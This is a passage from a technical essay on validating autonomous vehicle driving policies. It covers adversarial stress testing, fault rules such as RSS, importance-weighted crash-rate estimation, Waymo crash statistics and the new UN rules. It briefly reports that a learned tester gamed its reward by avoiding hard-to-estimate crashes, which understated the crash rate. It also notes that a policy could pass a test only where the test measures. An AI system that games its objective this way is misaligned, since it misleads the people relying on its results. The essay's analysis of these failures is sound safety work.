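Here $r_{\text{adv}}$ rewards interfering with the car under test, $r_{\text{eff}}$ rewards efficient driving, and the penalties cover collisions and bad driving. At $\alpha = 0$ the examiner tries to drive efficiently, and at 90 degrees it only tries to interfere. Varying $\alpha$ is useful for grading a test from mild to severe. But the designers defined interference with four terms, including one for blocking, and the examiner can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up, so no setting of $\alpha$ lets the test show how the car copes with an examiner that suddenly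 changes lanes.

### Go-Explore and the backwards algorithm

Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a tester that did not need the distance hint. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to complete several tasks before earning any reward.

Go-Explore keeps a pool of "cells", each of which stores the actions that led to it. In this version, a cell's label consists of the step number and a rounded version of the action at that step. The search repeats four steps:

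1. Pick a cell at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. Replay its stored actions, which lead back to the same situation because the agent controls everything random in the simulation.
3. Try random actions from there.
4. Add any new cells to the pool, and replace an old cell if the new route to it is better.

Leaving out some very small constants, a cell's score is

$$v\left(1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}}}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}}}}\right)$$

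where $v$ estimates the reward that can follow from the cell, $n_{\text{chosen}}$ is how often the search has started there, and $n_{\text{seen}}$ is how often it has passed through. The last bonus falls from 0.3 after one visit to 0.03 after 100, which shifts the search towards places it has rarely been. Nothing in the formula mentions the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

The labels are coarse, however, so a pedestrian at the kerb and one in the middle of the lane share a cell if they do roughly the same thing at the same step. The tester keeps only the better-scoring route. Koren and Kochenderfer accepted this so that the tester would not need access to the simulation's state.

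The backwards algorithm then looks for a likelier version of a crash that the search has found. It trains a neural network from a point just before the crash, where few steps remain, and moves the starting point back a step at a time until the network controls the whole run. Random variation in training means the network can depart from the original crash and find a likelier one. The original algorithm moves back only once the network does at least as well as the example, but Koren and Kochenderfer allowed a fixed number of training rounds per step to limit computing time.

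They compared Go-Explore with deep RL using PPO and with Monte Carlo tree search, which is related to the search in AlphaGo Zero. The car approached the crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, and each run lasted at most five simulated seconds.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance hint | Yes | No | No |
| Pedestrian's start, from the centre of the car's lane | 4 m | 6 m | 6 m |
| Steps per run | 50 | 50 | 100 |
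| Deep RL | Crash found, best reward | No crash found | No crash found |
| Tree search | Crash found | Crash found, best reward | No crash found |
| Go-Explore | Crash found, lowest reward | Crash found | Crash found |

In the easy scenario, the pedestrian's average behaviour leads to a collision, so the highest possible reward is 0. None of the three solvers got near 0 without the backwards algorithm. With it, deep RL and tree search both ended very close to 0. Go-Explore improved a lot but still scored lower than deep RL had without the algorithm. In the medium scenario, tree search scored higher than Go-Explore both with and without the backwards algorithm.

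The hard scenario is physically the same as the medium one, but the tester makes decisions twice as often. Even with only two options per step, that raises the number of possible sequences from about $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$. Go-Explore's rewards were very similar in both scenarios after adjusting for the extra steps.

Koren and Kochenderfer attribute deep RL's failures to the missing hint. This is plausible, but between the easy and medium scenarios they also moved the pedestrian so that average behaviour no longer caused a crash, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. They also gave the backwards algorithm batches ten times as large as the other solvers', so some of its improvement may come from more simulation.

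The driver under test is a bigger limitation. It was a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule-based formula for following the car ahead. It treats a pedestrian in the road as a car to stop behind and ignores everyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues had already called it "not a safe model" in the first car tests, because it could fail when people moved quickly from the kerb. Although Go-Explore shows that a search can reach a crash without being told to get close to the car, it does not show that the search can find a weakness the designers don't know about, as the adversaries did with KataGo.

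*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) presents a tester that uses curiosity to guide its exploration, and applies it to video games, driving and aircraft collision avoidance.

### Moving crashes to a better simulator

A detailed simulator, with realistic sensors and the full driving software, may be too slow for the many runs that RL needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer addressed this by finding a crash in a simple simulator and using it as the starting example for the backwards algorithm in a detailed one. They used a car and crosswalk similar to those in the Go-Explore study.

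| What the simple simulator lacked | Detailed steps, search from scratch | Detailed steps, starting from a simple crash | Simple steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Precise values for speed and position | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
| Smoothing of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Realistic laser sensing | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The method reduces the number of detailed steps, but not the total. In the first three rows, the simple and detailed steps together outnumber the steps in a search from scratch. The method still saves time if a detailed step takes far longer than a simple one. In DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA, it found a crash in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that rate, 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

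Some crashes in a simple simulator could not happen in a detailed one, so the method drops an example if it moves the starting point back five times in a row without finding a crash. Crashes that the simple simulator misses are harder to notice. A simulator without cameras, for example, can't produce a crash caused by low sun, so the method has no such crash to start from. Examples from an earlier search can therefore narrow the next one, much as an expert's hint can. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that starting from simple crashes could make it harder to find failures that exist only in the detailed simulator. They consider this acceptable when the aim is to find one instructive failure, but potentially a critical flaw when estimating the total probability of failure.

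### Crashes that nobody could avoid

The first car tests also show why testers need some expert knowledge. In two of the three scenarios, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blamed the pedestrian, whom the agent had steered into the car, and concluded that these crashes did not show how to improve the car. In the third, a pedestrian walked steadily towards the road, and the car did not react until they stepped onto the road. The clear fix was to make the car look for people beyond the kerb.

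The likelihood term helps a little, since people rarely run at moving cars. But Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues note that failures are almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line too late for any driving system to prevent a collision. As a driving system improves, it has fewer avoidable crashes, so unavoidable ones will make up a growing share of those the tester finds.

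To separate the two kinds, a tester needs a definition of fault. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2017. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. A driver is responsible for a crash if the situation became dangerous and the driver did not respond as the rules require. For two cars travelling in the same direction, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than

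$$d = \max\left(0,\ v_1\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_1+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_2^2}{2b_{\text{front}}}\right)$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, and $a$ is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{\text{rear}}$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_{\text{front}}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking, the third gives its braking distance, and the fourth subtracts the front car's braking distance.

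In an example with two cars at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration is 3 m/s², and braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The formula gives 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

The formula's result depends on inputs that people choose. If the rear car can also be counted on to brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to about 14 metres. If it still brakes at 4 m/s² but responds in 0.1 seconds, the distance is about 29 metres. A tester who assumed a human's response time for an RL driver could therefore blame it for following too closely at a distance that its faster response makes safe.

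### What RSS and a reward for variety changed

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, built RSS into the tester. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They also replaced the distance hint with one based on that fraction.

They trained one tester with the usual reward and one with RSS, then sampled 1,000 action sequences from each and kept those that ended in a collision. With the usual reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash. In one such crash, it slowed down as a pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side. With RSS, the car behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most of them it did so for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept it from stopping for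 a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

Part of this result follows from the new definition of failure, which excludes crashes without improper behaviour. The experiment is still useful because it shows that the tester could find plenty of crashes with improper behaviour.

What RSS counts as dangerous can depend heavily on the values chosen for it. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because the simulated driver had no delay, and gave both cars the same braking. At equal speeds, the formula then gives a safe distance of zero, so one car could drive bumper to bumper behind another without being in danger according to RSS. This made no difference in their experiment, which had only one car, but they warn that industrial users should choose the values with care.

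A second change dealt with repetition. They divided each crash trajectory into $n$ segments, found the centre $c^i$ of each segment, and measured how far apart two trajectories were on average:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert c_1^i - c_2^i\rVert$$

The tester received a higher reward for a crash whose trajectory differed from those of the best crashes it had already found. The experiment used two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians. Coming too close counted as a failure, even without contact.

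| Type of failure | Usual reward | With reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car drives too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the usual reward, all 25 failures were the same unhelpful kind, in which the lead car had stopped and a pedestrian then approached it. The reward for variety uncovered ten failures that pointed to flaws in the driving, without any rule about fault. However, it treats two crashes with the same trajectories as the same, even if the car braked late in one and never detected the pedestrian in the other.

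A tester's designers also have to decide how to combine several aims. In *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained testers to make a learned driver in CARLA break more than one requirement at once, such as finishing its route and avoiding collisions. Weighting the aims equally and adding them together tended to produce violations that were more severe. Keeping the aims separate and varying their importance during training tended to produce more violations and a consistently wider range of them. The two approaches were about equally effective in many cases, so neither is clearly the better default.

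### States that people label as dangerous

Experts may recognise danger without being able to write a formula for it. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) had people label moments from simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe, and trained a neural network to predict the labels. The driver under test was itself an RL policy, rewarded for driving fast without crashing. The tester controlled the eight nearest vehicles, which could change lanes, speed up, brake or carry on.

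At each step before a crash, the tester received

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted danger, $\sigma^2$ measures how uncertain the network is, $h$ is a simpler hint based on the distance to the car ahead, and $\beta$ puts the two on a similar scale. With a variance of 0.1, the human labels supply 90% of the weight. When the network is unsure, the simpler hint takes over.

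Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried replacing the labels with the driver's own estimates of how good each action was. They called a moment critical when the estimate for the best action was much higher than the average across actions. This only slightly increased the share of unsafe moments, which they attribute to two problems with the measure. A car surrounded by others at a safe distance has one good option, to hold its course, so the measure marks an ordinary situation as critical. When a crash is already certain, all the actions are about equally bad, so the measure doesn't mark the moment as critical.

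The human labels did better than the distance hint. In one of two test set-ups, the median share of moments that were improper under RSS was 32% with the labels and 21% with the hint. RSS is a reasonable check here because it played no part in training the tester.

The new reward leaves out the log-probability because Du and Driggs-Campbell had no good model of how likely eight interacting drivers were to choose each manoeuvre. Their tester therefore looks for dangerous behaviour whether or not it is likely. Because the search relies on labels, it can also miss dangers that the labellers overlook, such as a car passing a parked van too fast.

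### Assigning responsibility after the crash

In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (May 2026), Xiao, Yan and colleagues replay each crash to judge whether the driver under test was responsible. They keep the attacking vehicle's path fixed and replace the tested driver with a model of a careful and competent human, based on a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. The model waits 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 6 m/s² and never steers. If it avoids the collision, they hold the tested driver responsible.

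They compared their system, CARS, with three others on recorded city traffic.

| Scenario generator | Crashes the careful driver avoids | Time steps with implausible attacker motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The RL reward in CARS contains only terms for approaching the car, closing in from the side, hitting it and doing so quickly. It has no term for responsibility, although Xiao and colleagues describe responsibility as part of what CARS optimises. CARS uses the careful driver only afterwards, to sort the crashes. The high share seems to come mainly from how the attacker moves. CARS first learns from recorded traffic to represent several plausible manoeuvres at once, and the share fell to 45.2% when the researchers restricted it to a simpler representation.

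Because the sorting comes last, they could repeat it with other standards. A Japanese driver model avoided 79.7% of the same 408 crashes, and one that followed RSS avoided 97.1%. All three models avoided 73.8%, and none avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counts as avoidable depends on the choice of model.

The replay makes some crashes look more avoidable than they were. The attacker originally responded to the tested car, but in the replay it follows its old path even if the careful driver has slowed down. An attacker that could adjust might have hit the careful driver too. On the other hand, the careful-driver model cannot steer, so it will fail to avoid some crashes that steering would have prevented. This may be one reason the share fell to 57.5% on roundabouts. CARS has also been tested only with vehicles, so its results do not yet cover the crosswalk.

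A human standard can also be too lenient for an RL driver. At 20 m/s, the careful driver travels 15 metres before it starts to brake, while a machine that responds in 0.1 seconds travels 2 metres. A crash could therefore count as unavoidable under the human standard even though the machine had 13 more metres in which to prevent it.

Differential testing avoids this problem by using another driving system as the standard. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues ran two collision avoidance systems in parallel and searched for the most likely events in which the new one failed and the old one did not. The old system's success shows that the failure was avoidable, so the test needs no rule about fault. A car could be compared with an earlier policy or a rival RL driver, so the standard need not be limited to human ability. The search would still miss any weakness that both systems share.

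### Which inputs narrow the search

Removing the distance hint still leaves experts with a lot of influence over what a tester can find.

| Expert input | Effect |
|---|---|
| List of possible disturbances | Excludes everything not on it |
| Definition of failure, with or without RSS | Excludes events that do not count |
| Model of likely behaviour | Steers towards what the model treats as normal |
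| Distance hint or danger labels | Steer towards dangers that people recognise |
| Reward for variety | Spreads the search out, as far as the measure can tell crashes apart |
| Replay with a careful driver | Sorts crashes after the search |

The first two set hard limits on what the search can find. The next two only guide it, so a longer search or a better algorithm can partly make up for weaknesses in them, as Go-Explore did in the hard scenario.

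A mistake in sorting crashes is much easier to repair than a mistake in the search, provided the testers keep the crashes they reject. If a careful-driver model turns out to be too lenient, they can replay the same crashes with a stricter one. But if RSS was part of the definition of failure during the search, changing its values means searching again, because the agent was not rewarded for finding crashes that didn't count as failures under the old values.

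Building fault into the search can still be useful when nearly every crash involves a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, because sorting the crashes by fault afterwards would leave testers with almost no avoidable ones. They could run one search with RSS in the reward to collect avoidable crashes quickly, then sort the results of another run without RSS or a distance hint. The second search matters more for an RL driver than for a rule-based one, whose designers can often guess where its rules will fail.

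## Acceptance evidence: crash rates, independent tests and human reference drivers

A search for failures produces a list of crashes, but someone still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to approve. One way is to count how often it crashes. This suits an RL driver because nobody has to recognise its manoeuvres as good. But the squeezing policy would fail this test only after it had hit people.

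### How far a car has to drive without a crash

Suppose a car crashes $\lambda$ times per kilometre on average, and each crash is independent of the others. The chance that it drives $n$ kilometres without crashing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A dangerous car could have a clean record by luck, so we look for the crash rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

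If a car drives $n$ kilometres without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below $3/n$ (the rule of three). A car therefore has to drive about 2.5 million km without a crash to show that it at least matches the US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km.

Cars that are safer than the average driver often fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of driving 2.5 million km without a crash. A car that is twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If the car crashes once, it must drive 3.9 million km in total to reach the same confidence.

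Deaths are much rarer than crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet matches this rate takes between 345 and 440 million km without a death, or at least 545 million km if one death occurs. Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Even this fleet has only just driven far enough for a record without deaths to be convincing.

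The calculation also assumes that the driver and the traffic stay the same. If engineers retrain a policy after 2 million km, those kilometres are evidence about the old policy. Gigaflow's average of 3 million km between incidents does not count towards the total, because its policy drove among copies of itself.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), written by Waymo's own researchers, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) with nobody behind the wheel. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the fleet had 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

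*Rise of the machines*, a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving automated cars, while the human statistics include only crashes reported to the police. To make the two comparable, the researchers read descriptions of the automated cars' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 22% of 736 crashes met this test. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas.

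The estimate rests on only 64 crashes, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction also varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives 76% for Phoenix and 35% for San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo did not use freeways during the study period, and that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving safer.

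The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The IIHS figures imply that people in these cities are involved in a crash about every 400,000 km, roughly twice the national rate used above. Part of the difference may come from busier streets. Part also comes from the counting method, because IIHS counts every car involved, while the national figure counts a two-car collision once. A company that compared its city crashes with the wrong benchmark could make its cars look twice or half as safe as they are.

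Newer cars are also safer, whoever drives them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that accounted for this. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains little of the advantage.

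I think this is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people on the streets where they operate. The studies compare the results of a complete driving system, regardless of how it was trained, so they are not evidence for or against RL.

A low crash total can still hide a new kind of fault. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes over some distance. A machine prevents 80 of them but causes 12 of a kind that people never cause. Its total is 32, a reduction of 68%, but more than a third of those crashes are of the new kind. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) therefore compares the mix of crash types and also draws on earlier work about crash rates. If a type makes up a larger share of the machine's crashes than of people's, investigators know to examine it, although its share may have grown only because other types have fallen further.

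IIHS found that automated cars were seldom the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. That is reassuring, but a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind would not count as the striking vehicle. The 68% figure covers this fault because it includes every police-reportable crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Counting crashes on public roads puts other people at risk while the evidence builds up. Simulated traffic harms nobody, but if it is realistic, crashes are as rare there as on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train the surrounding cars to cause crashes more often, then correct the result mathematically for the increase. Their method estimates the overall failure rate, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the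 most likely failure.

The correction gives each simulated run $x$ a weight:

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

$P(u_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the surrounding cars make manoeuvre $u_k$ in situation $s_k$ in natural traffic, and $q(u_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability of the same manoeuvre in that situation in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the total number of runs.

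Suppose a driver in natural traffic would cut in sharply once in 10,000 opportunities, and the tester raises this to one in ten. A crash that follows the cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If the driver passed up an earlier opportunity in the same run, that step multiplies the weight by 0.9999 / 0.9, or about 1.11, giving 0.00111. Three such crashes in 1,000 runs give an estimated rate of 3.3 crashes per million runs, compared with an unweighted rate of three per thousand.

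In the main experiment by Feng and colleagues, the car under test crashed about once in 310 runs among the trained cars but once in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic, so an average crash in the test counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash.

#### How the tester learns when to attack

A formula estimates the chance of a crash within the next second or so to identify the most dangerous nearby car and manoeuvre. The neural network sets only the probability that the car performs that manoeuvre, from 0.1% to 99.9%. At all other times, the cars behave like natural traffic.

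The method is called "dense" because it trains only on critical states. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if nothing the surrounding cars do there changes the chance of a crash. In practice, they use the same formula to find the uncritical states, then remove them from the training data and join up what remains.

In one experiment, dropping uncritical states removed 99.3% of the steps, including every step of 80.5% of the runs. An ordinary RL agent with the same algorithm and reward made no progress, while the dense version learned to cause crashes. Feng and colleagues prove that dropping these states does not change the average direction of learning. It does reduce the variance, to 0.7% of its original value under an assumption that is reasonable early in training.

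To estimate a crash rate, the tester receives this reward at the end of a run:

$$r = \begin{cases} -W_{\text{tester}} \times W_{\text{data}} & \text{if the car crashed} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$W_{\text{tester}}$ is the run's weight under the policy the tester is learning, and $W_{\text{data}}$ is its weight under the policy that generated the training run. A single crash with a large weight can greatly change the estimate, so the reward trains the tester to cause important crashes often enough that each has a small weight.

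This reward has a loophole. A tester that learns only from its own runs can avoid the penalty by no longer causing the crashes that are hard to estimate. Feng and colleagues found that a tester trained this way underestimated the crash rate, which makes the driver look safer than it is. They closed the loophole by generating the training runs with a fixed policy that attacks 1% of the time. Reward hacking can therefore affect the tester as well as the driver.

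### Where the speed-up comes from

The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs with trained cars | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
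| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

A real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware drove alone on two test tracks in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio. This is a safe way to test planning and control on a real vehicle, but the Lincoln did not have to detect the other cars with its own sensors.

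The largest speed-ups in the reported range of 1,000 to 100,000 times come from easier tests. The track tests would have taken around 10,000 laps with the full traffic model, too many for a university group, so Feng and colleagues used a simpler one. The simulated results suggest that the speed-up with realistic traffic is closer to 1,000 or 2,000 times, which is still enough to make an otherwise impossible test practical.

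They also checked the corrected results against 234 million runs in natural traffic. The two methods gave matching crash rates, crash types, crash severity and near-miss distributions. Near misses are useful for judging unfamiliar drivers because a policy that always squeezed past other cars without touching them would have a low crash rate but unusually small gaps. However, the surrounding road users were all vehicles, so the method would need a pedestrian model before anyone could use it at the crosswalk.

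#### When the traffic model is wrong

Every weight depends on $P$, which Feng and colleagues fitted to recordings from two University of Michigan driving studies. If drivers cut in once in 1,000 opportunities but the model's rate is once in 10,000, each crash after a cut-in should count ten times as much as it does. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

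The recordings also show how people behave around human drivers. The Tartu policy often gave way when it had priority, and a driver behind it might overtake or brake late. A model fitted to ordinary traffic would underestimate such reactions, so $P$ is probably least reliable for the unfamiliar drivers that most need testing.

The test can also miss rare weaknesses that the danger formula does not anticipate. The surrounding cars would not try to provoke them, so the resulting crashes would occur only at their natural rate. Suppose a weakness of this kind caused an additional crash in one of every million runs of the two-lane test. The true crash rate would then be about seven times the measured one, but 91,000 runs would have only about a 9% chance of including such a crash. The estimate would be correct on average over many repeated tests, but most individual tests would miss the problem.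 Feng and colleagues did get accurate results for a second driving model without retraining the tester, which suggests that the method is not tied to one driver, but this result does not rule out a weakness as unusual as KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

Later work has tried to keep simulated traffic closer to real traffic. Bates, in *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, describes Mcity 2.0, which combines one of the Michigan tracks with a simulator that outside researchers can control remotely. Mcity 2.0 also collects traffic data from 21 intersections in near real time. Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, proposes continuously updating a simulated copy of the road with sensor data, and acknowledges that the results can only be as good as the model.

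Liu's framework also reintroduces an expert heuristic. Its risk score rises with the car's distance from the lane centre, so it overstates the risk of moving over for a cyclist, as lane-centre penalties in rewards do. Other terms in the score would still count passing too close as a risk.

### Criteria that training did not use

A company that tests a policy with the reward it was trained on will miss whatever the reward leaves out. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (November 2026) argue that a test should vary physical conditions that were fixed in training and use criteria absent from the training objective. They apply this to the J-turn, a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Fast turns like this might avoid some collisions that braking cannot, but few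 reviewers could judge one from their own driving experience.

The controller produces a schedule of five phases, each with fixed steering and pedal commands. Two thresholds largely determine the result: the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the change in heading at which it begins to counter-steer. The designers tuned the schedule to minimise

$$\alpha_1 \times \text{final heading error} + \alpha_2 \times \text{collision} + \alpha_3 \times \text{jerk}$$

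where the $\alpha$ values are weights and jerk measures sudden changes in acceleration. Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT*, report that a simulated saloon car ended within 10 degrees of a half-turn in 90.11% of trials. A sports coupé managed 70.57%.

The new test requires the car to turn 180 degrees, give or take 10, while the controller is active. A car can reach that heading and still be sliding sideways, so during the last half-second it must also rotate no faster than 20 degrees per second and travel within 15 degrees of its heading. These limits are meant to let normal driving resume.

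Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 simulated trials, one for every combination of four types of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds, three heading thresholds, day or night, and three lengths of time after the manoeuvre. The car completed the turn in 215 trials and met both requirements in 195, or 16.9% of all trials.

#### How much of the fall is real

The fall from 90.11% to 16.9% should not be treated as typical of RL drivers, because language-model agents tuned this controller by revising its commands after each simulated trial, which is not standard RL. The grid also varied the controller's switching thresholds, which are part of what the tuning produces. The study therefore in effect tested 12 versions of the controller, six of which passed no trials.

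The paper does not give an acceptance rate for the thresholds as developed. The best of the 12 pairs passed 56.2% of its trials. Trials that started half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road all failed, whatever the thresholds. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension, a problem real cars don't have. Without those trials, the best pair passed 54 of 72.

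| Trials | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| As developed, judged by final heading only | 90.11% |
| Best pair of thresholds, without the half-second wait | 75% |
| Best pair of thresholds, all conditions | 56.2% |
| All 12 pairs, all conditions | 16.9% |

The weather results are also weaker evidence than the overall figure suggests. The car passed 22.6% of trials in rain, where the road was most slippery, and 20.1% in clear weather. It passed only 4.9% in fog, but it was already rolling at the start of those trials, so either the fog or the rolling start could have caused the failures. The study shows that the controller is fragile, but not that wet roads make it more likely to fail.

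The comparison of criteria is more convincing. The test software's built-in score accepted any turn within 25 degrees of 180 and kept measuring after the controller had finished. It ranked a reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105 degrees best, with 54.2% success. Under the new criteria, no trial with that combination passed, making it one of the worst settings. The car typically turned 158 degrees and then drifted the rest of the way after the controller had handed over.

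Chandra Shekar and colleagues also performed two low-speed J-turns with a real Mini Cooper, which turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees. Two successes in two attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 22%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The real runs were more useful for checking the simulator. It had produced sideways accelerations of almost five times gravity, which no tyre can generate on asphalt, so a criterion based on those forces would have been meaningless. Its heading and sideslip figures matched the real runs much better.

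ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, applies to failures in which a controller behaves as it learned to, but that behavior is not good enough for the conditions.

A minimum gap between car and pedestrian would be a suitable independent criterion at the crosswalk. But if the designers retrained the policy until it passed, they would in effect have added the criterion to the reward. The policy might then keep the required distance where the test measured it and pass too close to pedestrians elsewhere. A company would therefore need to keep some test conditions and criteria secret from the people who train the policy, and replace any that had influenced training. In the J-turn study this separation was incomplete, since Arab also worked on the original controller.

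### What a human reference driver does

None of these methods determines how safe is safe enough. Regulators usually answer by comparison with a human driver, and a reference driver turns that comparison into a calculation. One well-known example is the careful and competent driver of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. In the version that Xiao and colleagues used to sort crashes, the driver waits 0.75 seconds and then brakes at up to 6 m/s². At speed $v$, the stopping distance is

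$$d = 0.75v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

At 10 m/s, the reference driver needs 7.5 + 8.3, or about 15.8 metres, to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the reference driver stops in time, so a system that hits the pedestrian fails. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the reference driver hits them at 6.8 m/s, so a system that hits them at the same speed passes.

Waymo's own reference model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is always watching the road. The driver's response time depends on how the danger develops instead of being fixed.

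An always-attentive driver is a higher standard than the average driver in crash statistics. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as noting that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". If careful drivers crashed 80% less often than average, a fleet that crashed 68% less often would beat the average but still fall short of the careful driver. Fleet data therefore cannot show that a system meets a careful-driver standard without an estimate of how often careful drivers crash.

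### The UN rules in late 2026

The new UN rules for automated driving consist of two documents with similar technical content. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and South Korea (Inside Global Tech, 2026). The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law.

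The UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but the binding Regulation is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, will take effect at the end of January 2027.

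Besides matching a competent and careful human driver, a system has to obey traffic law and be "free from unreasonable safety risk", in the words of the draft that Connected Automated Driving quotes. The authorities check whether the scenarios in the safety case cover the conditions the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the careful driver as a general concept and a "technology-neutral comparator". The rules do not define this driver by a single reaction time. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept. They could use a reference driver, compare the system's behaviour with that of human drivers, or combine the two, with no presumption that either approach is better.

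### Safe strangers and non-human faults

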